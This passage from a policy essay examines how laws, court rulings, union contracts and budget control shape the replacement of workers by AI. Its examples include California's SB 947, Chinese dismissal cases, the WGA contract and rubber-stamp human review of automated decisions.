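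These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Even then, they will regulate AI that judges workers, and a dashboard that only adds up closed cases probably isn't AI under the Act. An office could use such a dashboard to compare its caseworkers with AI agents, then replace the caseworkers, without breaking the employment rules.

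### Dismissal because of AI

Chinese courts have dealt with replacement more directly. A technology company in Hangzhou dismissed a worker surnamed Zhou and gave his work to AI. OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that the court found the dismissal unlawful because the company was not downsizing or in difficulty and could have continued the contract. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes a similar earlier decision by a Beijing arbitration panel about a man who collected map data.

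Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes a third case, which a court in Guangzhou published in June. A company had dismissed a graphic designer surnamed Wei with 41,000 yuan (about $6,000) in severance, citing "major changes in objective circumstances". Chinese law allows dismissal when such changes make a contract impossible to carry out, but the court ruled this dismissal illegal.

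These rulings don't depend on whether AI does the job better, so no score can override them. An unlawfully dismissed employee can generally claim reinstatement or double severance. For Wei, double severance would be 82,000 yuan, probably less than a year's pay, so a company that expected AI to do his job for years might willingly pay it. The rulings also don't help people whom companies never hire.

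California has focused on how employers make decisions. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have regulated AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. HR Dive reported that Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools". A narrower successor, SB 947, became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027.

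SB 947 forbids employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on an automated system's output. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that an employer who relies mainly on such a system must have a person corroborate the result. The employer may not rely on the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must also receive a notice with contact details for a person who can give more information.

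The word "incomplete" could matter a great deal to the caseworker, because the dashboard's record of Tuesday was accurate but left out the call with the widower. A caseworker facing dismissal for low output could ask the reviewer to consider that call. The law might also help someone like Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Pillion has a hoarse voice and has struggled with software that scores her empathy. But a reviewer may corroborate a result with the same data that produced it, and a careless one could just confirm that the caseworker closed one case that day.

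CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that lawmakers weakened enforcement from earlier drafts by removing workers' right to sue under the law. They also dropped its protection for app workers whose accounts a company deactivates. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $80 and the penalty is the only risk, an employer saves money by skipping reviews unless the chance of paying the penalty exceeds 16%. The state's Labor Commissioner can also seek reinstatement, which would cost the employer much more.

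### Bargaining over AI

Workers may do better if they have a say before the employer decides. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and the employer needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor their performance, such as a dashboard that counts each caseworker's closed cases. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system can also bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

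A works council has much less power to stop workers from being replaced. Before large job cuts it can usually insist on negotiations and compensation, but it can't forbid the cuts. Its power over technology has limits too. In 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did in those accounts.

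Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found in 2019 that German workplaces with works councils had less digital technology overall, but that councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding work. Although this is a correlation from a survey, it suggests that councils distinguish between technology that relieves workers and technology that threatens them.

American screenwriters won more specific terms after a 148-day strike in 2023. Under their contract, AI can't count as a writer, and a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated draft can't use it to reduce the writer's pay or credit. A studio also can't make writers use AI. The contract also sets minimum numbers of writers for many television series (Carpenter, *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers’ new WGA contract*).

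The pay rule is a defence against empty approval. A studio has to pay a writer the full fee for tidying up an AI script, so it saves little by doing this, unlike a translation agency that pays less for correcting a machine's draft.

The Writers Guild of America renewed its contract in April 2026 with 90% of votes in favour (WGA, 2026). The new contract runs until May 2030 and keeps all the 2023 protections. According to the WGA's summary, studios must also notify the union in writing if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems. The union can then ask to discuss payment, but the summary doesn't mention a right to refuse.

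The actors' 2026 contract instead allows AI performers only if they bring "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital double, as *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports. An arbitrator can settle disputes, and the union expects few uses to qualify. Still, AI could pass this test as it improves, whereas the writers' contract would not count AI as a writer however good its script was.

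Neither contract makes studios produce anything. The WGA's summary says the industry has shrunk, leaving fewer jobs and straining the writers' health fund, though it doesn't attribute this to AI. The contract also binds only the companies that sign it, and it can't stop audiences from watching AI-made videos from anyone else.

### Jobs reserved for people

Some laws reserve a title or a role for human beings. Oregon bars AI from using the title "nurse", and California has several such laws. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists most of the California laws in this table, all signed in September 2026 except AB 489.

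| California law | Rule | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| AB 489 | AI may not use titles that suggest a healthcare licence | Patients |
| AB 1979 | Clinics and hospitals may not let AI independently do clinical work that requires a licence | Patients and staff |
| AB 2148 | Public school employees and contractors must be people | Staff and pupils |
| SB 928 | California State University may not replace faculty with AI | Staff |
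| AB 1609 | Businesses must provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request | Customers |

AB 489 has applied since January 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law, Targeting AI Misrepresentation*. It lets patients know whether they are dealing with a nurse, but it doesn't stop a hospital from giving a nurse's work to AI under another name.

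AB 1979 protects the work itself, but less firmly than its sponsors first proposed. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) shows that the April version required a professional to exercise independent judgement when approving an AI-based decision and forbade clinical decisions based solely on AI output. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires a facility to take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise such judgement. A facility might meet that requirement by allowing a nurse to disagree with the AI, even if the nurse never has time to do so.

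A role reserved for humans can easily become a formality. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. If the report is right, the insurer still needed a few doctors to sign the refusals, but hardly relied on their judgement.

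The number of jobs a reserved role protects depends on how long each approval takes. Suppose AI drafts 600 care plans a day and a nurse must approve each one. At 12 minutes a plan, a nurse can approve 35 in seven hours, so the hospital needs about 17 nurses. At one minute a plan, it needs two, though a nurse still approves every plan.

Minimum staffing rules are harder to reduce to a formality in this way, because they require a certain amount of human time rather than just a human signature. When the Australian state of Queensland limited how many patients each nurse could have on certain wards, deaths fell at the hospitals under the rule and did not clearly fall at the others, according to a 2021 study by Matthew McHugh and colleagues in *The Lancet*. The study did not examine AI.

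Reserved roles can also harm the people they are supposed to serve. Some American states let nurse practitioners, who have advanced training, prescribe medicines without a doctor's supervision. Morris Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that this lowered the price of a routine child health check by 3% to 16%, with no sign of more infant deaths. Reserving the work for doctors had protected their incomes at families' expense. A law that reserved every benefits decision for a caseworker could similarly make claimants wait nine weeks for money that an AI agent would have paid within days.

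Patients can also go elsewhere, and some will ask a chatbot if a clinic's nurse costs more and takes longer. AB 1979 applies its ban to health facilities and medical offices, but adds only privacy duties for companies that offer health chatbots directly to consumers. Public support for reserving office jobs for people would probably be weak too, since Friis and Riley found moral objections mainly to automating work such as therapy and ministry.

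### Named people and appeal bodies

Wiles and colleagues propose a human owner for every AI agent, while SB 947 requires only a contact person. British banking has tested a similar idea since 2016. Regulators require banks to name a senior manager for each important area, and they can fine that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many couldn't get into their accounts. A regulator later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure TSB managed its main supplier properly.

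Abarca had real influence over how TSB prepared for the move, unlike a caseworker with 84 seconds to approve each AI decision. It is therefore more useful to name as responsible whoever sets the caseload and chooses the software. A Californian bill on health workers also tried to stop institutions from shifting blame onto workers. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have prevented companies that made or used an AI tool from escaping liability because a health worker had failed to overrule the tool. It would also have banned retaliation against workers who did overrule it.

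Claimants need someone who can reverse a decision, whether a person or an AI agent made it, and an independent tribunal can do that. British tribunals have recently ruled for the claimant in roughly two-thirds of hearings about the country's main disability benefit. People with strong cases are more likely to persist, so this isn't the error rate for all claims. But it shows that many people need a body outside the department that refused them.

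An appeal body can also approve decisions without scrutiny. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, which would cut the work on each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise the draft, and the agency would investigate any disagreement. This would put pressure on referees to sign, because revising a draft would take longer and prompt an investigation. Nevada could reduce this pressure by having referees reach their own view before they see the AI's.

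Tribunals protect claimants rather than staff, since they overturn caseworkers' decisions as well as automated ones. A ruling has little effect on other claimants unless the tribunal can order the agency to correct similar cases, a power that might have ended Robodebt sooner.

### Control of the savings

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to use it only after public review and approval. This would catch some bad systems before they harmed anyone. But public pressure can also remove a system that works, as it did in Flint.

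Control of budgets may matter more than control of software. From 1989, residents of Porto Alegre in Brazil helped decide how to spend the city's investment budget, and many other Brazilian cities copied the process. Sónia Gonçalves found in 2014 that cities using it spent a larger share of their budgets on sanitation and health, and that fewer infants died. But residents kept this power only as long as politicians supported it, and Porto Alegre suspended the process in 2017.

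In the benefits office, how far staff and claimants have to compete would depend on who controls the budget. Thirty caseworkers who each close 12 cases a day at £20 a case cost £7,200 a day. With AI agents, the same 360 cases cost £13 each, or £4,680, most of which pays the equivalent of 16.5 caseworkers to review decisions and redo the failures. The £2,520 saved each day would pay for another 10.5, so the office could keep 27 of its 30 caseworkers without spending more. About ten of them would be free to handle objections, visit people at home and phone those who had given up.

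The widower would probably be better off in that office than in the original one. But claimants might reasonably prefer to have the £2,520 added to their benefits, and a finance minister might prefer to keep it. If the government put the service out to tender and compared bids on cost per case, a contractor without the extra ten caseworkers could bid £13 against the office's £20. The office would lose unless the tender required every bidder to provide the same human help.
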